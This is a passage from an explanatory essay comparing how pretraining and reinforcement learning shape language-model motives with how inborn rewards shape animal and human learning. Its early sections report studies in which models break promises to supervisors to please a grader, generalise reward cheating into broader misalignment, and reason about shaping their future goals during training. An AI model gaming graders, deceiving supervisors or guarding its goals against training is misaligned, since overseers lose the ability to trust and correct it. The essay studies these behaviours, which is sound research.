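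All four models then received the same further training. They were trained first to imitate about 2 million sample conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation, which needs neither a separate reward model nor new attempts from the policy. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

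After the further training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one pretrained on ordinary data, which conflicts with the idea that a model simply becomes what it reads. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to suppress. In versions of the experiment where the bad documents came only near the end of pretraining, the models remained more misaligned afterwards.

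Timing mattered less for the good documents. When they were added only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after all its training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout pretraining. Developers could therefore change the alignment prior of an existing base model without starting again. However, average performance on seven general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

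These experiments show that pretraining can shape how a model answers questions about what an AI should do. They are weaker evidence of what it would do over a long task with real tools, which models of this size cannot handle well. The later training also put little pressure on this behaviour. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking. It included no RL with verifiable rewards, so the experiments cannot show whether a good alignment prior would persist through a long run that rewards success above all else.

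### What changes as RL continues

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied that kind of pressure. They tested whether a model was following its developers or its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. The model behaves the same way in either case when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what the developers wanted.

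Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents written like ordinary pretraining text. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The difference in how often the copies broke the promise shows how much their behaviour depended on what they believed the grader would reward.

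The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run that trained its abilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of the RL run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version also broke the promise about 87% of the time without any invented documents, so it was the belief that the grader valued honesty that changed its behaviour. When it held that belief, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it had not simply become less honest.

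Tests of programming style gave a similar result. The documents might claim that users preferred one way of writing a loop and the grader another. As RL went on, the model increasingly used the style the documents attributed to the grader, on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than others. The model's behaviour changed much less when the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, so it is unlikely that RL had just made the model more suggestible.

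This is good evidence that reward can change what a model steers towards, and it counts against the idea that pretraining permanently fixes a model's motives. It is compatible with the updater view, because the model probably knew about graders from pretraining and had plenty of chances to think about them during RL. It doesn't show that the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake, because the test would give the same result if the model sought approval as a means to something else.

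Reading a model's reasoning does not settle the question either. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. OpenAI also found that a model's reasoning about the purpose of a test could become so elaborate by the end of this kind of training that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

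RL can also spread bad behaviour beyond the task that rewarded it. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misaligned in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues report that researchers have seen this after training that openly rewards cheating. In their own tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points, and a version that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted by 86.

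How developers describe cheating during training can affect how far it spreads. In inoculation prompting, they add a training instruction that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour. The model earns the same reward for the same act, but it is now following instructions instead of defying them. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly reduces the wider misalignment, although the behaviour can still generalise badly. This fits the updater view, since the model presumably thinks about the act differently when it is allowed. It also suggests a role for pretraining, because in human text a person who cheats against instructions is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways.

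Tice and colleagues found that training a base model on documents about well-behaved AI made it much more likely to choose well. But this good prior did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more broadly. So the prior's influence on a model's character may depend on what later training rewards, as its influence on abilities does.

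*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to predict which traits will spread. Let z be a trait of an answer, such as whether it speculates about the grader, and let w be the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. The change in the trait's average level is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w × Δz].

The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if it tends to occur in answers whose probability is rising. The second term covers changes in the trait within the answers themselves. A trait doesn't have to cause success to be selected. If speculating about the grader merely happens to accompany correct answers, RL will make it more common.

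The paper tested this during RL on school mathematics. It treated patterns of activity inside the network as traits and held their scores fixed so that only selection could act. A trait's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the trait changed, although the size and course of the change varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace some of the argument about what selection should favour, but a pattern of activity in a mathematics problem is much simpler than a motive.

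A model's existing goals may also influence how training changes it. Højmark and Newman (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions might shape future models. It appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. These cases came from evaluations, but OpenAI describes similar reasoning by an internal model during RL. Højmark and Newman guess that GLM-5.3's habit came from reward-seeking. If such reasoning changes what a model does in training, its current goals help determine which behavior the reward strengthens next, as with the person who turned down law school. This could preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

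### An experiment to separate the accounts

Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining and kept the later training the same, while Højmark and colleagues followed a single RL run from one prior. An experiment that varied both the pretraining and the later training could distinguish between the accounts much better.

Researchers could take three copies of a base model and train one on extra documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about AI that games its graders, and the third on neutral text of the same length. A fourth model would need its own pretraining run, without text about AI, graders or RL. Each model would then go through the same long RL training on mathematics and programming, in two versions, one where cheating would never earn reward and one where a model could fool the checker on perhaps one problem in twenty. The researchers would regularly measure how far each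 model followed its grader and how it treated people in unrelated conversations.

| Account | If cheating never pays | If cheating sometimes pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining sets the motives | The models stay different | The models stay different |
| Reward strengthens existing thoughts | Little change | Reward-seeking rises first in models that already think about graders |
| Selection favours reward-seeking | Little change | All the models end up seeking reward, given enough training |
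| Success at tasks erodes niceness | Niceness declines in every model | Niceness declines faster |

The two middle accounts would be the hardest to separate, because a model trained on no text about graders might still learn about them during a long run. The timing of reward-seeking would help. If it appeared when the models began to reason about the checker, and much later in the model with the filtered data, that would support the updater view. If it rose at a similar rate in all four models, the strength of selection would matter more than the text they were trained on.

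The method of Højmark and colleagues would cause a problem here because its invented documents would teach the filtered model about graders just before the test. The researchers would need to apply the method to a copy of the model and then discard the copy. Even then, the result would show how the model behaves once it knows about graders, and it might not have known about them during training. A second test could avoid the documents by giving the model an easy way to change its recorded score without doing the task, and a way to do the task without getting the score.

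## What is inborn in the brain's reinforcement learning

An animal's genes have to supply whatever it starts with, including the signals that count as reward. The developers of a language model choose its reward and the text it learns from, but neuroscientists have to work out what an animal's reward is and which part of the brain produces it.

Their main lead is dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into much of the rest of the brain. In experiments on monkeys in the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that these neurons fired when fruit juice arrived unexpectedly. After a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, their firing dipped. The pattern matches the reward prediction error used in many RL algorithms,

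δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the learner's estimate of future reward in situation s, and r, γ and s′ are the reward, the discount and the next situation. Expected juice gives an error of about zero, and missing juice gives a negative one.

In the standard account, dopamine carries this error to the striatum, a region deep in the brain, where it strengthens or weakens connections. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, list findings that this account has trouble explaining. In one experiment, only one of two targets earned a monkey juice, and the targets swapped roles from time to time. After the monkey discovered a swap at one target, its dopamine response to the other changed before it had any new experience of that target. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*,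 reject the standard account and argue that dopamine helps an animal identify what caused a reward.

Neither account explains why juice counts as a reward in the first place.

### A learner and its training signals

Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that supplies its training signals. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes says that a region learns from scratch if, before it has learned anything, its outputs are no more useful to the animal than random ones. Byrnes thinks this is true of more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex (the folded outer layer), the striatum and the cerebellum. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which work from birth.

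On this view, genes still specify a lot about the learning regions, including their learning rules, their large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns at each age. A neural network with random parameters similarly has an inductive bias but no skills. Learning from scratch can even produce behaviour that most people would call instinctive. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn to sing it by trial and error, and every bird of its species would end up with much the same song.

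In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the hypothalamus and brainstem to tax software, which has separate rules for many cases. One rule might produce goosebumps in the cold, and another might respond to hunger by making food more rewarding and reducing fertility. Some rules produce behaviour directly, as when a mouse flees from an expanding dark shape overhead, while others provide primary rewards. Byrnes suggests that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because similar learning algorithms receive different rewards. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from this inborn reward function.

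So in the terms used for language models, a newborn animal has a weak starting policy, apart from its reflexes, and a very elaborate reward. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone supports this view in the magazine Asterisk, arguing that rewards for survival and reproduction alone would come too late for a young animal to learn from them, so evolution must have added many intermediate ones, such as rewards for play and exploration. These give the animal frequent feedback throughout its life, which is the advantage of dense reward over sparse reward.

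Marblestone's best example is birdsong. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorised song, and the error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, so a simple detector for food or pain could not produce it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain may use many training signals at once.

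Byrnes gives several arguments that the cortex and cerebellum start without useful content. One is based on granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to mix their inputs in partly random combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, far too many for the genome to specify each connection, and in genetically identical flies the equivalent cells have different connections. Neurons that receive these mixtures would have to learn what they mean before they could use them. This is a good argument about circuits that receive input from granule cells, but not every part of the cortex has them.

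Another argument for learning is that all parts of the cortex look alike and probably run similar algorithms, although adults use them for tasks as different as vision and language. Learning explains how one algorithm could come to do both. But similar circuits could also have different connection strengths at birth, so their resemblance doesn't show that the differences in function are learned.

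Byrnes's main reason for confidence in the hypothesis is that it has kept producing satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain, which is hard for anyone else to check. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would probably reject the hypothesis because they think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules.

### What cell types can show

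Some support comes from atlases of the mouse brain that sorted millions of cells by which genes were active in them, reviewed in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026). The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but the greatest variety of neuron types is deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different areas of the cortex mostly contain the same types.

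Chen and Macosko describe the contrast as two scaling laws. If a region has N neurons, the number of cell types grows roughly as N^k, with k below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the others. A learning region can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, much as a neural network can be enlarged by adding more of the same layers. A region that stores hundreds of separate reflexes and drives needs specialised parts for each. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to move in a precise sequence, timed to fit the animal's breathing.

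We would expect this if Byrnes were right, but it is not an independent test, because Chen and Macosko took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes, whom they also thank for help with the writing. They propose an interpretation of existing atlases and did not measure whether any region starts out useless. The number of cell types is also little evidence of how the cells are connected. A cortex built from a few types could still have useful wiring at birth, and a brainstem could need hundreds of types to control breathing and digestion without having an elaborate reward function.

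Experiments that stimulate particular cells give more direct evidence about reward. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating specific groups of neurons in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair or shame. These cases show that activity in the deep regions can produce strong motives, but an adult's shame may also depend on decades of learning what is shameful.

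### Rewarding a concept with no fixed address

If the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't easily specify social rewards. Suppose it would benefit an animal to feel good when a friend is happy. Each brain learns its own concept of a friend and stores it in a different pattern of neurons, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons to connect to the reward. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, after an older puzzle about how symbols come to refer to things in the world.

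Genes can specify reactions to simple sensations. The cells of the retina are in predictable places, so genes can build a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape and makes the animal run away. This would explain why mammals have a second, mostly inborn visual system in the brainstem, alongside the visual cortex. But the inborn system cannot recognize a colleague or a debt.

Some alignment researchers make a broader version of the argument. They compare the genome to a developer who wants an AI to value trees but cannot tell, before training, how the AI will represent a tree. By the same reasoning, the genome could not directly specify circuits that detect when someone is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner, or that recognise a sunk cost and produce the usual human error about it. They conclude that simpler inborn machinery must produce these values and biases indirectly.

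One possible reply is that learned concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone, so genes could target them there. But people born blind also care about others, even though their brain areas take on very different functions. Still, the argument that genes are unlikely to reach learned concepts is less secure than it once seemed. One supporter put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at only a few percent, then raised it to 30% in 2024 because of gradient routing, a technique that makes a neural network store chosen kinds of learning in chosen places. Genes might do something similar.

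Byrnes's answer, set out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is that genes never need to know the address. A learned predictor finds it. Fear of spiders is the simplest case. An inborn detector in the brainstem responds to small skittering shapes by making the body tense and turning the eyes and attention towards them. Elsewhere, a predictor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and learns to anticipate the tension. In a simple version, its prediction is Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and each weight changes by

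Δwᵢ = η × (actual tension − predicted tension) × xᵢ.

The predictor gives more weight to neurons that are active when a spider appears, wherever those neurons are. Later, the words "there's a spider behind you" activate some of the same neurons, so the predictor can trigger the tension by itself.

Other neurons are active too, so the person might also learn to fear the basement or the friend standing nearby. In a discussion of the theory, Byrnes replies that attention shifts about ten times a second and the reflex pulls it to the spider, so most of what the predictor learns is about the spider. Later experience would also reduce any fear of the friend. If the friend appears without a spider, the predicted tension exceeds the actual tension, so the rule above lowers the weights for the friend.

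Feelings about other people take more steps to produce. Inborn detectors of faces, voices and human movement together signal that another person is present. Byrnes proposes that this signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's. A predictor that learned from one's own pleasure then responds to the other person's, and the brainstem can use its output as information about how that person feels.

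A further inborn variable records whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Leaving out most of the detail, the reward might be

reward = a × f × d,

where a is how important the encounter seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and d is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem upset. A friend's distress is then unpleasant, which produces compassion, and an enemy's distress is pleasant, which produces spite.

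The same circuit could explain the wish to be admired. It responds most strongly during eye contact or when someone calls out a greeting, when the other person is usually thinking about you. If they are pleased at that moment, it is usually with you, so over many encounters you learn to seek their approval. Byrnes suggests that people who respond mainly to direct contact would come to care more about being admired, while people who also respond strongly to others at a distance would become more compassionate.

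Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors but much less confident about the social circuits. Nobody has found the neurons that signal another person's presence. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are friendly towards it, which seems to fit the proposed circuit. Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism would also explain this, such as an inborn reward for hearing a happy squeak. Byrnes still calls the latest version of the proposal, from May 2026, a sketch, and Marblestone thinks a serious test would require years of large brain-mapping projects.

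### Skills that come from wiring rules

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) gives the starting policy a much larger role. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt, so Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from a clever learning algorithm. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with different lengths and layouts, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

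Genes cannot list every connection in a large brain. Zador estimates that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters at two bits each, which is some 600,000 times too few. (The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could list all their connections.)

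Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Evolution has to find short rules that generate useful wiring, and short rules may tend to produce circuits that work in many settings. Learning then builds on these circuits. For example, young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but each map depends on the place they explore.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether short rules could produce a skilled network. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, the "genome", had 322 times fewer parameters and learned to generate the first one's connection strengths from labels for each pair of neurons. The network it produced classified 94% of digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained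 network and 10% for a random one. When the genome had 1,038 times fewer parameters, the network it produced classified 79% correctly.

In this case, the genome gave the networks a better starting policy but did not make them learn faster. On a harder set of photographs, compressed networks started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as randomly initialized ones, as though they had begun further along it.

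The bottleneck helped more in an RL task in which a simulated cheetah earned reward for running forwards. Cheetahs that started from random networks often found odd solutions, such as sliding on their backs. Those that started from a compressed network ran normally from the first attempt. When gravity increased by half, the compressed networks also adapted much faster than trained networks copied without compression. The bottleneck seems to have removed tricks that worked only under the original conditions.

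These results weaken the argument that a small genome must leave the cortex without inborn skills, but they don't show that real genomes encode such skills. A human cortex would need compression of around 100,000-fold or more, although the method's smallest possible genome grows much more slowly than the network it describes. The method also derived its "genome" directly from trained networks, as if children inherited what their parents had learned, which does not happen under natural selection.

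*Core Knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) offers a different argument for inborn structure. It proposes that infants have separate systems for representing objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps another for social partners. The object system leads infants to expect things to hold together and move along continuous paths. Such a system gives infants some of the concepts they learn with, which is more than a bias about how to learn.

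*Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers* (Izard et al., 2009) tested babies who were about two days old on average and had had little time to learn about number from sight. The babies heard sequences with a fixed number of syllables, such as 4 or 12, and looked longer at pictures with the same number of shapes.

Byrnes would ask whether such a result is reliable, whether the baby could have learned the skill, and which part of the brain is responsible. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because flashing lights and music can produce the same response. A three-month-old has also had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. And if the brainstem directs a newborn's behaviour, an inborn skill is not evidence of an inborn concept in the cortex. Byrnes also criticises Zador for treating the brain as a whole without asking whether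 its parts differ in how much they learn. For example, an inborn preference for a certain kind of digging might be enough to produce the deer mice's burrows.

Experiments on faces show how much this distinction matters. Zador cites monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces when they first saw them. *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation* (Arcaro and colleagues, 2017) conflicts with this result, reporting no such preference in three monkeys raised without seeing faces. Those monkeys also lacked the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces, though they had patches for other categories. The missing patches support Byrnes's view, since they suggest that the cortex needs experience of faces before it devotes an area to them.

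### A slow learner that trains a fast one

Zador also describes evolution as an outer learning loop that changes the genome over generations, with the number of offspring as its reward. An inner loop changes the connections between neurons within one life. If the outer loop favours animals that learn quickly, it can produce a good learning algorithm as well as good instincts.

Wang and colleagues worked out a similar arrangement in detail, but without modeling evolution. Their outer loop is dopamine-driven learning over many tasks within an animal's life, and their inner loop is activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They assume that the prefrontal cortex and connected regions form a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and can carry information from one moment to the next.

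An artificial network of this kind was trained to choose between two levers whose payout probabilities changed with each new problem. After its parameters were fixed, it kept learning through changes in its activity alone. On new problems, it settled on the better lever about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this task.

The fast learner was also adapted to its environment. When the two levers' payout probabilities always added up to 1 in training, a success on one lever was evidence against the other, and the network found the better lever sooner. In another task, it learned faster during periods when the payouts kept changing, as people do. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its connections.

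In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow saw monkeys acquire this kind of skill. He showed them two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced the pair after six trials, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues of their own work. After enough pairs, the monkeys learned to guess on the first trial and pick the right object from then on, whichever side it was on. The artificial network did the same with images it had never seen.

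This account also explains why dopamine responses reflect knowledge of a task's rules. The prefrontal network can infer that the targets have swapped, and the reward prediction uses that inference. But the simulations show only that dopamine-like training could produce a fast learner, and only when the network practises on many related problems. Byrnes could accept nearly all of this account, since the prefrontal network learns from scratch. In Zador's version, evolution is the outer loop, so an animal could inherit a fast learner, but only as much of it as the genome can encode.

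The proposals overlap, but each has something to lose.

| Proposal | What genes mainly supply | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch with inborn rewards | Reward signals, reflexes and learning rules | Skilled behaviour that depends on the cortex before any learning |
| Inborn structure | Wiring rules that produce skills or concepts | Skills or concepts that never develop without particular experience |
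| Slow and fast learning within a lifetime | A slow learner able to train a fast one | Specialised fast learning in an animal with no experience of related tasks |

### Which cue made the rat sick

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click whenever they licked it. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxin and gave others electric shocks. Later, they tested the flavour separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

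During training, the flavour always came with the flash and click, so each rat's experience was equally consistent with either being the cause. Yet the rats associated illness with the flavour and pain with the flash and click. This preference is an inductive bias in the same sense used for language models. A learning rule that treated all cues alike would have produced no such difference.

The result favours inborn structure in how animals learn. *Selective Associations in One-Day-Old Rats* (Gemberling and Domjan, 1982) makes it unlikely that the rats had learned the bias from months of earlier experience in which food, and not flashing lights, upset their stomachs. In that study, newborn rats associated taste with illness and the texture of a surface with shock, but not taste with shock or texture with illness. Evolution could still have been the outer loop that produced the bias, because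 bad food has had a taste over many generations.

Byrnes can also account for the bias. Genes could wire taste signals to the predictor for nausea and touch or sound signals to the predictor for pain. This wiring would determine what each predictor can learn without storing information about any particular food. This is a fair answer, but if inborn wiring can determine which causes a rat is able to consider, "learning from scratch" is compatible with much of what Zador means by inborn structure.

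### Animals that stop earning their food

Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961, when they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with food as the reward. Some animals learned a trick well and then got worse at it.

The Brelands taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank". The pigs did this eagerly at first, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about 10 minutes to carry four coins roughly six feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a container instead rubbed them together for minutes at a time, much as raccoons handle prey. The Brelands called this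 instinctive drift.

Rooting and rubbing earned no food and delayed its delivery, so a learner that maximised food would have dropped them. The drift is strong evidence against any account in which food reward alone shapes a policy that starts out neutral. Zador's view predicts that inborn behaviour will persist despite training.

Byrnes's view explains why the drift took so long to appear. As a pig learned that coins led to food, its predictors would have started to trigger inborn reactions to food whenever it held a coin. Rooting may also be rewarding in itself. Timberlake, Wahl and King (1982), in *Stimulus and Response Contingencies in the Misbehavior of Rats*, found something similar under controlled conditions. Their rats picked up and chewed ball bearings that signalled food, even when they could get the food without handling them. The drift is harder to explain with a fast learner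 in the prefrontal cortex, which should have learned that tossing coins delayed the food. The Brelands' report is a set of cases without control groups, so it cannot show how common such drift is.

### Games without familiar objects

Human adults bring a far richer prior to a new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) built a simple game with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door. Players were told only the controls and finished in about two minutes on average. The researchers then changed the graphics but kept the rules and layout the same.

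Replacing the familiar objects with plain coloured blocks more than doubled the time players took to finish the game. Players did even worse when they couldn't tell which parts of the picture were objects, or when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. In the hardest version, the average time rose to over 20 minutes. An RL agent with no prior training needed far more practice than people to finish the original game, but hiding what the objects were made little difference to it.

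The experiment shows that much of people's speed on a new game comes from what they already know, and that general expectations about objects matter more than recognising a key. This fits Spelke's proposal well, because infants understand something about objects long before they know what keys are for. But the players were adults, who could have learned both kinds of knowledge, the general kind earlier and more thoroughly, as Byrnes would expect. They may also have played enough games to become fast learners of new ones, as Wang and colleagues would expect. To separate inborn knowledge from early learning, researchers need very young subjects or animals raised without the relevant experience, as in the studies of newborn rats and face-deprived monkeys.

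### Early habits that last for weeks

In *Dopamine Encodes Deep Network Teaching Signals for Individual Learning Trajectories* (2025), Liebana and colleagues followed mice from their first attempts at a task until they were experts. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and each mouse turned a wheel to report the side. The mice passed through different strategies. Some came to use the patterns on both sides, while others relied mainly on one. A mouse's strategy early in training predicted the one it would use weeks later.

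The researchers also measured dopamine in the striatum. The dopamine signals reflected only some of the links between patterns and choices, and which ones depended on the mouse's strategy. Stimulating dopamine release strengthened those links and had different effects from an ordinary reward. These results are hard to reconcile with a single prediction error broadcast to the whole brain. They fit better with the many separate training signals that Byrnes and Marblestone expect. An artificial network that received several such signals reproduced the researchers' results.

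The finding is good evidence that a starting policy can have lasting effects on what animals learn from reward, even when they all have the same task and reward. It is much weaker evidence about genes, because laboratory mice of one strain are nearly identical genetically. Their early preferences for left or right may come from chance events in development or from experience before the task. Both Zador's wiring rules and Byrnes's randomly connected cortex could allow such variation. Researchers could measure how much of the bias is inherited by running the same task on several inbred strains, with pups raised by foster mothers from the other strains. They would then test whether mice resemble their genetic relatives in both their early habits and their later strategies.

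## How far the comparison between brains and language models holds

People learn from reward, so researchers often treat them as evidence about what an AI trained with reward would be like. The quality of that evidence depends on how well the parts of the two systems match. The table shows one way to match them. Its column for people mostly follows Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, but Zador would add more inborn skill to the first row.

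| Role | Person | Language model trained with RL | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Reflexes at birth; for a later task, everything learned so far | The base model | A network with random parameters |
| Inductive bias | Inborn wiring and learning rules, plus earlier experience | Network design, training algorithm and what pretraining made similar | Network layers suited to a board, and a search that uses the exact rules |
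| Reward | Primary rewards, such as food when hungry | An automatic check or a reward model's score | Win, draw or loss |
| Learned reward model | Predictors of coming rewards, which keep learning | A network trained on people's comparisons | None, though the network forecasts the result |
| Outer loop | Evolution, and arguably culture | Developers who change the data, rewards and settings between runs | Developers who designed the program |

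The learned reward model is the part of language model training that least resembles the brain. A brain's predictors forecast rewards, and later events correct those forecasts. The result of each game corrects AlphaZero's forecasts in a similar way. But a language model's reward model supplies the reward, and developers often leave it unchanged during a training run, so an error such as overrating flattery persists throughout the run.

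Reward also determines more of AlphaZero's behavior than of a language model's. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that if AlphaZero earned 1 for losing and −1 for winning, it would become very good at losing. In the board game Reversi, that amounts to mastering a different game. If developers reversed the reward for a language model, its answers might become unhelpful, but at least at first they would still be in good English, because the model learned grammar in pretraining.

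### Imitation with and without a motive

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes thinks 99% of the explanation for a current language model's skilled output is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He explains a brain's skilled output as part of a plan, with the desire to carry out that plan coming from past and present rewards.

A language model's predictions are also its actions, so learning to predict a word makes it more likely to write that word. A brain predicts sights and sounds but acts by sending commands to muscles. There is no simple way to translate those predictions into commands, so someone may know every note of a violin sonata and still be unable to play it.

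People need a motive to imitate. In Byrnes's example, you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model needs no such motive to continue text in either person's style. Byrnes adds that language models don't imitate people perfectly, because they sometimes generalise in ways no person would and because much of their training text is fiction or raw data.

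One reader objected that some human learning looks more like absorption than learning from reward. At around 8 to 12 months, infants come to understand that hidden objects still exist, and the reader suggested that they pick this up, unrewarded, from adults who treat objects as permanent. Children seem to absorb grammar in the same way. If they also absorb kindness from their surroundings, it might be more robust than we would expect if they learned it through reward.

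Byrnes doubts the example, since no child has grown up among adults who treat objects as temporary. Byrnes also cites a study in which chicks behaved as if hidden objects persisted, although they had never seen another animal or been in a situation where expecting this would have helped them. On kindness, Byrnes argues that people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest instead, so each kind act is a choice that depends on what the person wants. The reader largely agreed, but still wondered whether early imitation might shape the social drives people later act on.

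Byrnes can explain object permanence as an expectation, which a brain can learn through prediction alone. The chicks fit less well with the view that most of the brain starts without useful content, unless their behaviour came from the brainstem. Grammar and accent are harder for Byrnes to explain because they affect how children speak as well as what they expect. He could attribute them to a wish to fit in, and he allows that such motives may be unconscious and indirect. But an unconscious motive could explain any act of copying, which makes the claim hard to test.

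### Prediction first or reward first

A language model first learns to predict from text that developers chose, then learns from reward. In a brain, the two kinds of learning happen together. As one reply to Byrnes's post on reward functions notes, reward drives behaviour and attention, which then direct predictive learning. A child who loves keys and spends the afternoon playing with them will get good at predicting what keys do, but will learn little about hammers. The child's prior when faced with a locked chest the next day therefore depends partly on earlier rewards. Researchers can save a copy of a language model when RL begins and call it the prior, but there is no single point in a person's life when RL begins.

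In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model on prediction before RL does lasting damage. A model can reduce its prediction error by learning which symbols tend to follow which, without learning the reasoning that produced them. For example, models often number list items from 0, as Python does, even when the instructions say to start from 1. Han and colleagues suspect that RL cannot then break such habits, and they propose using reward to teach models to reason from the start.

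Researchers tested how well reasoning transfers by giving six models simple tasks in two esoteric programming languages, a kind invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells. In Befunge, the program is a grid, and execution can move across it in any direction. Each prompt included the language's full rules and worked examples. Average accuracy was about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had been through extensive RL for reasoning, did far better than the others in Brainfuck. It copied a five-character string in 95% of attempts and printed two-letter words in 64% to 71%, but it sorted five items in only 1%. In Befunge it had no clear advantage, and no model wrote a working factorial program.

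This shows that the models' skill in Python did not transfer easily. We can't conclude that the order of training caused this, because none of the models had learned from reward first. The best model, o1, was trained in the usual order, which suggests that later RL can repair some of the weakness.

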